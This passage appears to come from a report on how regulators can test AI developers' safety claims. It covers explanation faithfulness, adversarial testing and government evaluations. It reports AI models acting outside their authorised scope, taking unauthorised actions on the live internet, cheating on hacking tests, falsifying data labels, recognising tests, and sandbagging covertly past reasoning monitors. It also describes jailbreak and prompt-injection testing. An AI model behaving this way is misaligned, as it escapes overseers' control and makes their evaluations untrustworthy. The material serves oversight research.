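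METR found that this was a miscount. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted that as a "no". The correct result was 15 "no" answers and one non-answer. METR dropped this objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

Even with the right count, the survey had serious weaknesses:

- The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 15 could have chosen it while believing that the probability was 40%.
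- The survey's title and introduction told respondents that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. A heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Anthropic followed up only with people who had given worrying answers. A respondent who had misread the question and given a reassuring answer would have had no similar chance to correct it.
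- METR's earlier experiments on software developers had made it doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work.

METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But selective follow-up can bias a result without pressure, because it corrects errors in only one direction.

METR also objected to the argument around the survey. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for all other fields without showing that AI would automate it before, for example, dangerous biology. Anthropic also concentrated on full automation, although progress could still accelerate enormously if AI did all the engineering and experiments while people chose the research direction.

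METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It was persuaded by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that the model had largely automated any risky field. Anthropic had also privately shared some useful evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, but METR did not consider this sufficient by itself.

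Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company seemed less sure of this rating than before, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Anthropic also raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request an external review of the report but had not done so (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

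### When a conclusion is probably right but poorly supported

The automated-research report's conclusion was probably true, but a regulator would still have had reason not to accept the report, because much of the evidence for that conclusion appeared only after the release. Anthropic's next model would have no record of public use on its first day. If the regulator had accepted the survey once, Anthropic could reasonably expect to use another for a model that might be much closer to the threshold.

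The regulator would also be wrong to reject the conclusion. That would give the public the impression that Opus 4.6 was more dangerous than the regulator believed, and a flawed survey alone does not justify withdrawing a product. In the EU, the Commission can ask for better information even if it lacks the serious concern required to request risk reduction.

The regulator should therefore record separately how risky it believes the model is and whether the developer has shown this. It should also name any outside evidence it relied on. The conclusion would then apply to Opus 4.6 but not to a more capable successor, and the developer would have to supply better evidence before its next comparable decision. Following METR's recommendations for the survey, the regulator could ask Anthropic to recruit more respondents, word the questions neutrally, report how long people had used the model, and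 let them give any percentage or at least choose "<1%".

A regulator would need to adjust METR's severity grades for this purpose. METR defines a critical issue by its effect on METR's own view of the conclusion, so outside evidence can make a serious flaw in the developer's argument look less severe. METR acknowledged that without such evidence, it might have classed some of the issues with the automated-research argument as critical. A regulator could avoid this by grading the developer's argument on its own before considering other evidence.

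A regulator should also check whether seemingly separate pieces of evidence share a source. METR agreed with Anthropic partly because months of public use had gone well. If Anthropic cited both that record and METR's agreement, a regulator who treated them as independent would count the same months twice.

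## Checking whether an explanation is true to the model

Unlike a test score, which records what a model did, a model explanation is a claim about why the model did it. Reviewers have to check whether that claim is faithful before giving it any weight, because a clear, sensible explanation that fits the decision can still be false.

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit. According to the Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Vienna court hearing the dispute saw clear signs that this information was false.

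She could see that something was wrong because the explanation contradicted the refusal. If the agency had blamed a low income, the explanation would have fitted, and she could not have checked whether it was true. Explanations often come from a separate program that approximates the model after the decision, and the approximation can be poor. A company may also prefer a reason that sounds lawful, and most people would believe that a lender cares about income. A reviewer therefore has to compare the explanation with the model's behaviour.

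### Changing the input

If an input drives a decision, changing that input should change the decision. Suppose a lender tells a regulator that low income drove its refusals. The regulator takes a random sample of 1,000 refused applications, raises the income in each to the median for accepted applicants, changes nothing else, and reruns the model. It then restores the incomes and changes only the postcode, to one where the lender accepts most applicants. Finally, it changes both. The results below are invented.

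| Change made to the 1,000 refused applications | Refusals that become acceptances |
|---|---|
| Income only | 40 |
| Postcode only | 260 |
| Income and postcode | 500 |

Changing income alone reverses 4% of the refusals, and changing postcode alone reverses 26%. The 95% margins of error are about 1 and 3 percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference, and the lender's explanation is at best badly incomplete.

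Changing income and postcode together can also reveal reversals that changing either one alone misses. Suppose no application reverses under both single changes, and all 300 that reverse under one of them also reverse under the combined change. The other 200 reverse only when income and postcode change together. Income therefore played a part in 240 refusals, six times the 40 that reverse when only income changes.

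A larger rise in income might reverse more refusals, so the regulator should try several sizes. If the model also uses the loan-to-income ratio, the regulator must recalculate it, or the test will understate the effect of income. The regulator should avoid changes that create impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job, because the model's outputs for them reveal little about how it treats real people. To find out why the lender refused a particular person, the regulator has to run the test on that person's application, because the totals don't show the reason for an individual refusal.

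The regulator must also check that the lender is answering with the same model it uses for customers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies companies that change their answers to a regulator while treating everyone else as before. It shows that a regulator must not rely on a public dataset to catch this, because a company could easily fool the regulator. Applications from the lender's own files would help, since the regulator can check that the model still refuses the people it originally refused.

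### Removing a component and randomising the model

When a developer attributes a behaviour to a component inside the model, a reviewer can test the claim by switching that component off. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests for help with weapons, and the developer says that one pattern of internal activity is responsible. When the reviewer suppresses that pattern, refusals fall to 20%. Almost any damage to a model might change its behaviour, so the reviewer also needs to suppress a random pattern of similar size for comparison. When the reviewer does this, refusals stay at 94%.

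This result would show that the model needs the pattern in order to refuse, but not that the pattern does what the developer thinks. A pattern that only detects chemical terms would pass the same test, because a model that can't recognise a dangerous request won't refuse it. If refusals had stayed near 95%, the reviewer still couldn't conclude that the pattern was irrelevant, because another part of the model might have taken over its function.

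Another test randomises the whole model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) applied it to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's decision. The paper compared maps for a trained model with maps for an untrained model with random internal values, and with maps for a model trained on shuffled labels, where a picture of a zero might be labelled "seven". A faithful map should change in both cases, because the model no longer makes its decisions in the same way.

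Many of the maps barely changed. Some resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using the model. Only two of the methods fully passed, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023).

Later work made the failures look less conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task and the data. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, saliency methods highlighted the right object and gave clearly different maps for a random model. In an image with only one object, almost any map will highlight that object, so similar maps for the trained and random models are less surprising.

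Passing the test shows that an explanation depends on the model, but the explanation could still be wrong. The test is still an easy way to reject bad methods, and a regulator could require developers to run it on the model under review. Researchers can check correctness more directly by planting a known flaw in a model and seeing whether the method finds it.

### When the provider and the examiner have opposed interests

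Reviewers can also run several explanation methods on the same decision. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) compares four methods on one model's decision about a person described by twelve inputs. One method attributed a large share of the decision to the first input, while another attributed the most to the ninth.

Bordt and colleagues argue that better software can't resolve such disagreements, because a complicated model has no single true measure of how much each input contributed. The methods give different answers because they address different questions, all of them reasonable. One method measures how the output changes for people very similar to the applicant, another compares the applicant with a reference group, and others look for the smallest change that would reverse the decision.

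Engineers debugging their own model can learn from every answer. A bank that has refused a loan, however, wants a decision that the customer can't easily contest, and it can choose the answer that suits it. Bordt and colleagues show how much room it has:

- It chooses the explanation method and its settings.
- It chooses the model. Two models that agreed on 94% of their predictions could give different explanations even for people they treated alike.
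- It chooses the reference group, which can shift almost all the credit from one input to another.

The choice is especially wide for counterfactual explanations, which state what change would have led to a different decision. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each applicant in a standard German credit dataset with 20 inputs. A bank could truthfully tell a customer that €10,000 more income would have secured the loan, and omit that changing an input more embarrassing to the bank would also have secured it.

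They conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model's decisions directly. Without that access, the examiner cannot check whether the explanations relate to the model at all.

The argument shows convincingly that a true explanation can mislead by being selective, and that the examiner should design the tests. But its conclusion that the explanations are useless is too strong. A counterfactual is a definite claim that one query to the model can refute. Examiners can also use explanations to decide where to start in a model with thousands of inputs. If the lender in the credit example had given income as its reason in writing, the regulator would have found both a model that relies on postcodes and a misleading statement to customers.

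Regulators could limit the bank's choice by making it fix the method, settings and reference group in advance. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) defines cherry-picking against such a specification, set independently of the results. Fixing these details would not stop the bank from choosing among equally accurate models until it found one whose explanations it liked. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) warns that such choices can stay hidden at most levels of audit. Even retraining the chosen model from the same code and data would not reveal them, so an auditor would need records of the models the bank rejected.

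### What a single explanation can prove

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a remote AI service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their white shoes. A rejected guest can confirm that their shoes are white, but not that the bouncer turns away everyone in white shoes.

It is provably impossible to verify a single explanation of a single decision from outside the company, because some lawful rule would always have produced the same result. A company that follows that rule and one that only claims to can therefore give the customer identical answers.

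Someone who sees many decisions can look for two applicants who match on every feature the company may lawfully use but receive different results. One such pair proves that the company uses a feature it should not. Le Merrer and Trédan measured how rare these pairs are by training 30 small neural networks on the German credit data, with four protected features: employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner. Replacing one of these with another real applicant's value changed between 0.27% of decisions (sex and marital status) and 2.27% (being a foreigner). Replacing all four changed 4.25%.

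If a fraction *p* of pairs reveals the problem, the chance that *n* random pairs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 99% sure of finding at least one, an examiner needs

*n* = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − *p*)

This gives about 1,700 pairs for sex and marital status, and 107 when all four features change together. Le Merrer and Trédan report 2,555 and 160 for 99% confidence, but those figures are for 99.9% confidence.

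They conclude from these numbers that detection is hard. That is true for a customer, because a company can block anyone who submits hundreds of applications. But a regulator with a legal right to query the model could easily run a few thousand pairs, so their result is a good reason to have an authority do the checking. Some doubt remains even if the regulator finds nothing, since a company that discriminates more rarely than the examiner assumed could pass.

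### Written reasoning as evidence

A model's written reasoning has a similar weakness, and it may mislead even when no one at the company intends it to. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) attributes this to training, where developers judge the reasoning by whether the answer is right. A model can reach the right answer without following the reasoning it wrote down.

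*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models reason, describes several ways a model's stated reasoning can differ from how it reached its answer. Models change their answers when someone reorders the options in a multiple-choice question, then give logical-sounding reasons that don't mention the order. They can correct a mistake internally while leaving it in the text. They also agree with a user's false belief despite having the right information, and write a justification. Models trained to reason at length before answering often have the same fault. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers that found such models often don't reveal when they have used a hint.

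The hint test also changes the input. The tester asks a question normally, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. Suppose the hint leads a model to switch to the suggested answer on 200 of 1,000 questions, and the written reasoning mentions the hint in 60 of those 200. The disclosure rate is then 30%. The tester should also repeat the questions without a hint to learn how often the model changes its answer anyway.

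Some written reasoning may still be useful despite a low score. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. An account that omits one influence may still report the others accurately. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything, but it might need written steps to carry out a long plan. A tester can check whether a model relies on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or inserting an error and seeing whether the answer changes.

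A reviewer assessing a safety claim mainly needs to know how often the model would omit what they are looking for. Take the developer whose coding model never wrote down a plan for sabotage in thousands of test tasks. Suppose a model with no such plan would never write one down, and a model with a plan would keep it out of the whole record 70% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a clean record is then 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, which is very weak evidence that the model has no plan. If a model with a plan would keep it out only 5% of the time, the ratio is 20. A hint test can't establish that percentage, because a model might hide sabotage more carefully than it hides a hint, or find sabotage harder to hide.

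Reviewers also need the reasoning itself, since the final answer may leave out some of it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this divergence in open-weight reasoning models. OpenAI agreed to show Transluce unedited reasoning, which is better evidence than a summary would be.

In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built a tool that describes in text the internal computation behind each word a model writes. They trained a classifier on these descriptions to find where the reasoning stops being faithful, and report that the approach generalises to other datasets and model designs. A regulator would still have to ask how the researchers decided which examples were unfaithful, because the classifier can only be as good as those labels.

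### Should findings about internals count towards approval?

A verbal account of a model's internals can be as misleading as the model's own reasoning. In a natural language autoencoder, one part describes the model's internal state in words and another tries to rebuild the state from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that a description can make this possible without being faithful. A high reconstruction score therefore can't replace tests that change or remove the thing described.

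Konrad and colleagues argue that regulators should not make approval of a model depend on understanding its internals. They accept that examining the internals can reveal failures that ordinary tests miss. But societies let surgeons operate without knowing how their brains reach each decision, relying on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. They would approve a particular use of a model instead of the model in general, and only under six conditions: a limited domain, independent checks, monitoring after release, a named responsible party, a route of appeal, and a procedure for revoking approval. Even excellent interpretability evidence could not make up for a missing condition.

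They support this with two findings by other researchers. A clinical study found a gap of 53 percentage points between the detection of hazard information inside a model and the model's output behaviour. In tests of steering a model's behaviour, ordinary prompting and further training worked better than sparse autoencoders, a leading tool for finding concepts inside models.

Both findings mainly concern whether understanding a model helps people correct it, while a reviewer usually wants to know what is wrong with it. In the clinical study, the model's internals contained information about hazards that its output did not reflect. A reviewer who read only the output would have missed this information, which is also a reason to examine the internals.

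The best argument for requiring internal evidence is that a model could deceive its evaluators. A model that recognises tests could behave well in all of them, and inspecting its internals may be the most direct way to find a hidden aim. Konrad and colleagues accept this argument and call such evidence necessary where it is the only reliable signal, but they deny that it is sufficient for approval or necessary for every use.

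Their comparison with surgeons also suits some risks better than others. A surgeon builds up a record, and a medical board can act on early failures before many more patients suffer. Credit and medical models make many similar decisions, so their regulators can learn the same way. But a regulator can't wait for a record of catastrophes. Bordt and colleagues point out that a society unwilling to give a company any discretion would have to forbid black-box models and require ones people can read directly. That is feasible for credit scoring, but not yet for frontier language models.

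For now, regulators should treat evidence of a problem inside a model differently from a failure to find one. Strong evidence of a hidden aim, confirmed by removing or altering the component involved, would justify delaying approval. A search that found nothing should count only as far as the developer can show that the method finds hidden aims when they exist. Regulators would also have to require a minimum search from every developer. Otherwise, a developer that looked and reported a problem would do worse than one that never looked.

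### What European law asks of an explanation

The Austrian case reached the EU's Court of Justice because the Vienna court did not know how much Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. An expert appointed in Vienna thought this should include the mathematical formula and the value the company had assigned to the woman for each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores produced by the same rule over a twelve-month period, so that the woman could check the information.

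The Court of Justice held that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Dun & Bradstreet might meet the requirement by saying how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the real profile differed from the result the company had given the woman, it also had to explain how it had arrived at the real profile.

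"Actually applied" is a standard of faithfulness that a general account of how credit scoring works would not meet. But the court suggests a counterfactual explanation, and the company can choose among many true counterfactuals. The recipient would also find it difficult to verify the explanation without access to the model.

The court's ruling on trade secrets partly makes up for this. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Data protection authorities can also demand any information they need for their work, so they are much better placed than the customer to test an explanation.

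These rights apply to decisions about individual people, so they don't require a developer to explain why its model would not help with a cyberattack. The European Commission would have to use its powers under Article 91 of the AI Act to get that explanation.

### US rules on credit refusals and bank models

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. That duty remains in force, but much of the official guidance on applying it to AI is no longer in effect. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said in a circular that the duty applied equally to complex and black-box algorithms. Konrad and colleagues note that the bureau later withdrew it.

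In a further circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI could not rely on the reasons in its sample checklist if those reasons did not accurately and specifically identify why they had refused the applicant. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew a number of guidance documents, many of them about the Act or Regulation B, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance on Immigrant Fair Lending* (2026). Anyone citing the 2023 circular should first check whether it was among them.

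In the trade column *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, Liput (2026) reports that the bureau issued a "Circular 2026-03" in May 2026. This may be a mix-up, because the number and content closely resemble those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03. The Act and Regulation B are safer authorities.

Bank supervisors have also loosened their guidance. On 17 April, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011 and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies recommend "effective challenge", in which objective experts with enough influence to secure changes examine a model critically. Where a model's theory is hard to evaluate, they suggest interpretability measures or comparison with other models as more practical options.

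The guidance is not enforceable, and examiners will not criticise a bank for ignoring it, though they can still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor model management. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, adopted the same text in *Model Risk Management* (2026) and rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

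In the autumn, the OCC (2026) published a separate framework to help examiners assess banks' use of AI, which it now calls "Super Intelligence". The framework applies mainly to generative AI and agents. It covers testing, documentation and independent challenge, and leaves much to the examiner's judgement. A bank may therefore face no direct penalty for using an unfaithful explanation only to validate its own credit model, but it risks breaking the law if it gives a customer the same false reason for refusing them credit.

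## Testing the developer's claims adversarially

In the credit example, the regulator changed incomes and postcodes to see whether the lender's explanation would fail. Testers can apply this adversarial method to most claims in a safety case, looking for conditions under which a claim fails instead of collecting more cases in which it holds.

The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how much the choice of test matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the evidence came from very hard hacking exercises in which OpenAI planted a second, easier target outside the assignment. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

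AISI, which has no legal powers over OpenAI, used a different test of whether Astra would stay within scope. It simulated hard hacking exercises in which somebody appeared to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra acted maliciously outside the exercise, for example by trying to get harmful code into open-source software. AISI later reported that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models.

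Both results can be true, because Astra may resist a planted target well and still do badly in AISI's scenario. But OpenAI's general claim about scope now needs an exception that its planted-target test did not reveal. OpenAI had cautioned that the test provides limited evidence about other tasks.

### Turning a claim into a test

Testers have time to test only a few claims, and the structure of the argument determines which ones matter. If the conclusion depends on all of its supporting claims, refuting any one is enough, so testers should start with the claim that has the weakest evidence. If the developer offers two claims and either would be enough to support the conclusion, as DeepMind did with stealth and situational awareness, testers have to refute both.

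Testers should write down what result would refute a claim before they run anything. A single confirmed case refutes the claim that a model never attacks outside targets, but testing the claim that it does so in fewer than 1% of runs requires a count. AISI found 60 cases in 499 runs, a rate of 12% (95% confidence interval roughly 9% to 15%), which clearly refutes "below 1%" in that scenario. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out the internet more explicitly, Astra misbehaved in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%. The true rate could be as high as about 1.3%, so this result neither refutes nor establishes "below 1%". Unless the testers have fixed the rule in advance, the developer can cite the low percentage as support while a critic cites the two attacks as a refutation.

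The next step is to repeat the developer's own tests, which catches measurement errors. OpenAI corrected Astra's published health scores 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the test. OpenAI also found that, in a protein-binding test, some interim versions of the model had used a variable's name to work out how many answers were correct. Repeating a test exactly also repeats any weakness in its design, so testers need new tests as well.

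New tests should use stronger elicitation than the developer's. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the experts' 80%. But it refused many questions, and OpenAI calculated that counting every refusal as correct would raise the score to 90%. Astra's real ability lies between these scores, so it could be above or below the experts'. Testing a version trained without refusals would narrow the range.

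Test results also depend on how much time and computing power the agent gets. AISI found that raising the usual caps on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a web browser that lacked some of its normal protections, so a one-day test would have recorded a failure. Astra then took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

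Testers also have to check that a success is genuine. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tests, for instance by searching the internet for the solution. The Decoder gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. A model that cheats successfully looks more capable than it is, so testers could wrongly reject a developer's inability claim. Testers can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated, because models did not consistently admit to cheating and called cheating wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore reads transcripts by hand and uses an automated monitor, which slows its work. But if the developer has claimed that the model respects limits, an attempt to cheat counts against that claim whether or not it succeeds.

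Finally, testers should report how much effort they spent looking for failures along with the failures they found. OpenAI estimated that one part of its automated search for weaknesses in Astra's safeguards used 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one AI chip), not counting the computing used by the attacking models. Four private firms also looked for jailbreaks in Astra (ways of getting a model to give help it should refuse) and found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria, but OpenAI doesn't say how many hours they spent. Finding none after a week of skilled work is much stronger evidence than finding none after an afternoon, so a regulator should ask how many hours the testers spent, how many attempts they made and what access they had.

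### What each kind of access can test

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) explains how the level of access limits what an auditor can find. Black-box access lets testers send inputs and read outputs, as a customer can. White-box access adds the weights and everything the model computes. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, code, training data and help from the developer's staff.

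| Access | What testers can do | Claims they can test | What they cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Set tasks and try to defeat the safeguards | The product refuses certain requests; the model behaves well on given tasks | Whether the model is unable or merely unwilling; whether the model or a separate filter stopped a request |
| Weights | Retrain the model, alter its internals, search for failures more efficiently | The model lacks an ability even without its refusal training; a safeguard survives retraining | How the company uses and monitors the model |
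| Documents and staff | Examine training, internal results and deployment plans | Test questions were not in the training data; monitoring covers every place the model runs | How the model behaves in situations nobody has tried |

Casper and colleagues argue that testers should have access to a model's weights even if customers never do. The number of possible inputs is too large to explore from outside the model, and other researchers have removed most of a language model's safety training by retraining it on a few harmful examples. Retraining can also bring out an ability that a model doesn't show in ordinary tests. In October 2026, for example, AISI assessed openly available protein models whose developers had left dangerous data out of training. The safeguard worked, but AISI warned that retraining might undo it.

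Developers worry that sharing the weights would let somebody steal them. Casper and colleagues suggest letting testers run any procedure on the model without being able to copy it. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) would prefer testing on the developer's premises but consider it not yet feasible. They propose protecting remote tests with secure hardware, confidentiality agreements and similar measures.

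Outside testers currently get more access than customers but less than full access. The four firms that attacked Astra's safeguards could see which stage had blocked a request. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tested a version without the usual refusals. Apollo Research had three days, and could read the model's written reasoning for two of them. It could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra's with that of the older GPT-5.5.

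Because DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, could download and examine it without the company's permission. But downloading an open-weight model doesn't give testers access to the developer's internal records or let them question its staff.

Limited access matters most when testers find nothing. One serious failure found through the public interface is enough to refute a claim that the product is secure, and access to the weights would add little. But testers who find no failures may have lacked the access they needed to find them. Casper and colleagues are therefore right to insist that auditors publish what access they had alongside their results.

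### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails on each run with probability *p*, and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would still occur 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. So 300 runs without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and a claim that it is below 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 such runs. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

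One of Apollo's tests of Astra, which OpenAI published, shows how easy it is to misread such a bound. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo then ran the task 20,000 more times with prompts that explained the harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. The upper bound on the falsification rate for those runs is 3/20,000, or about 1 in 6,700, so even 20,000 runs without a falsification don't support a claim of "below 1 in 10,000".

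At the original rate, Apollo would have expected about 34 false labels in the 20,000 runs. The explanation in the prompt almost certainly changed the model's behaviour, so the bound applies only to prompts that include it. Most people who ask a model to label data won't explain what would happen if it lied. The runs also repeated a single task, so they give a precise failure rate for that task but almost no information about how the rate varies across situations.

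Tests with several prompts can have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose testers run 30 prompts ten times each and see no failures in 300 runs. If the model's success or failure depends entirely on the prompt, they have only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 1%. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends that evaluators adopt an explicit statistical model for their results. A regulator could ask for that statistical model and check which runs it treats as independent.

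Results from even 30,000 independent runs apply only to the kind of use those runs sample. If a developer draws test tasks at random from real traffic, it can apply the bound to similar traffic until customers start using the model differently. A developer that writes its own tasks has to show that they resemble real use.

The bound is also a weak guide to the risk from attackers, who choose their inputs and can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one success. Attackers also learn from their failures, which can improve their odds. Gray Swan, a security company, therefore reports the chance of at least one success within a set number of attempts. It estimated this chance at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol when attackers had 15 attempts per scenario to hijack the model through instructions hidden in outside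 content.

### What government testers have found

AISI has published the most detailed government results. In December 2025, it reported that models had progressed from apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 to tasks that typically require ten years of experience. The inability argument in the 2024 cyber template, which compared the model with an apprentice, would no longer work for such models. UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025) notes that AISI could get past the safeguards of every system it tested, though the safeguards had improved.

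OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes targeted testing for cyber and biological risks and feedback from nearly 200 early partners. The Decoder reported that AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

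OpenAI said other outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for this. The objection is strong. Blocking known jailbreaks shows that OpenAI fixed the reported faults, but not that the same experts would need more than another six hours to find a new jailbreak. AISI would have had to attack the repaired system again to find that out.

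An ongoing testing arrangement would make such rechecks easier. OpenAI described one in which AISI began testing ChatGPT Agent's and GPT-5's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued without tying the work to a single launch.

AISI also examined whether people could monitor Astra. Without writing any reasoning, the model could solve mathematics problems that take a skilled person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. It followed instructions about what to write in its reasoning on 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. AISI concluded that these abilities could help Astra evade monitoring. Because time was limited, it could not complete tests on longer tasks, so it made no claim about whether Astra does evade monitors. OpenAI published these findings and the results on out-of-scope attacks in the system card. When it released Astra, it monitored the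 model's actions and full reasoning in most products where the model can use tools.

The recent American results mostly compare capabilities. CAISI estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best models. In July, CAISI and AISI jointly found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models on hacking. These findings matter for policy, but neither evaluation tested a developer's argument that its model is safe. CAISI has also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). The public can't judge what the agreements have achieved while CAISI withholds its results.

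Strong elicitation can itself be dangerous. To measure the most that models could do, AISI used to switch off developers' cyber filters and allow internet access. In late July 2026, it found 19 cases, across 122 attempts at two challenges, in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet, according to AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026). The agents targeted real people and organisations but failed, and AISI knows of no harm. It has since tightened its security, and its later test of Astra used simulated systems with no real network. Simulations are safer, but a model may detect that they are not real.

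### Models that recognise tests or hold back

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. METR's doubts about Claude Opus 4.6 were based partly on this, and Astra's figures suggest the problem is growing. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about its alignment, because of these rates and the short testing period.

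If a model with a hidden aim recognised every test and behaved well, it would pass 30,000 tests as easily as 300, so running more tests wouldn't expose it. Testers have to make the tests harder to recognise, which is difficult. AISI placed an open-source agent in a closed test environment and took steps to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name and reconstructed part of its research schedule.

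OpenAI tried to make its tests more realistic by replaying 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. The replay was far from perfectly realistic, since Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had written about a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so written awareness doesn't explain the improvement. But a model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning, and this comparison could not exclude those cases.

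Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered whether AISI's hacking scenario was a simulation, and it sometimes spotted inaccuracies in the scenario. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that the targets are fake, AISI's result is much weaker evidence about real use. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated and then acted against real targets. AISI is running further experiments to measure how much this belief affects behavior.

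Sandbagging is harder to rule out because a model that fails on purpose can look like one that lacks the skill. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. On software tasks, the monitor caught none of Astra's deliberate failures. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

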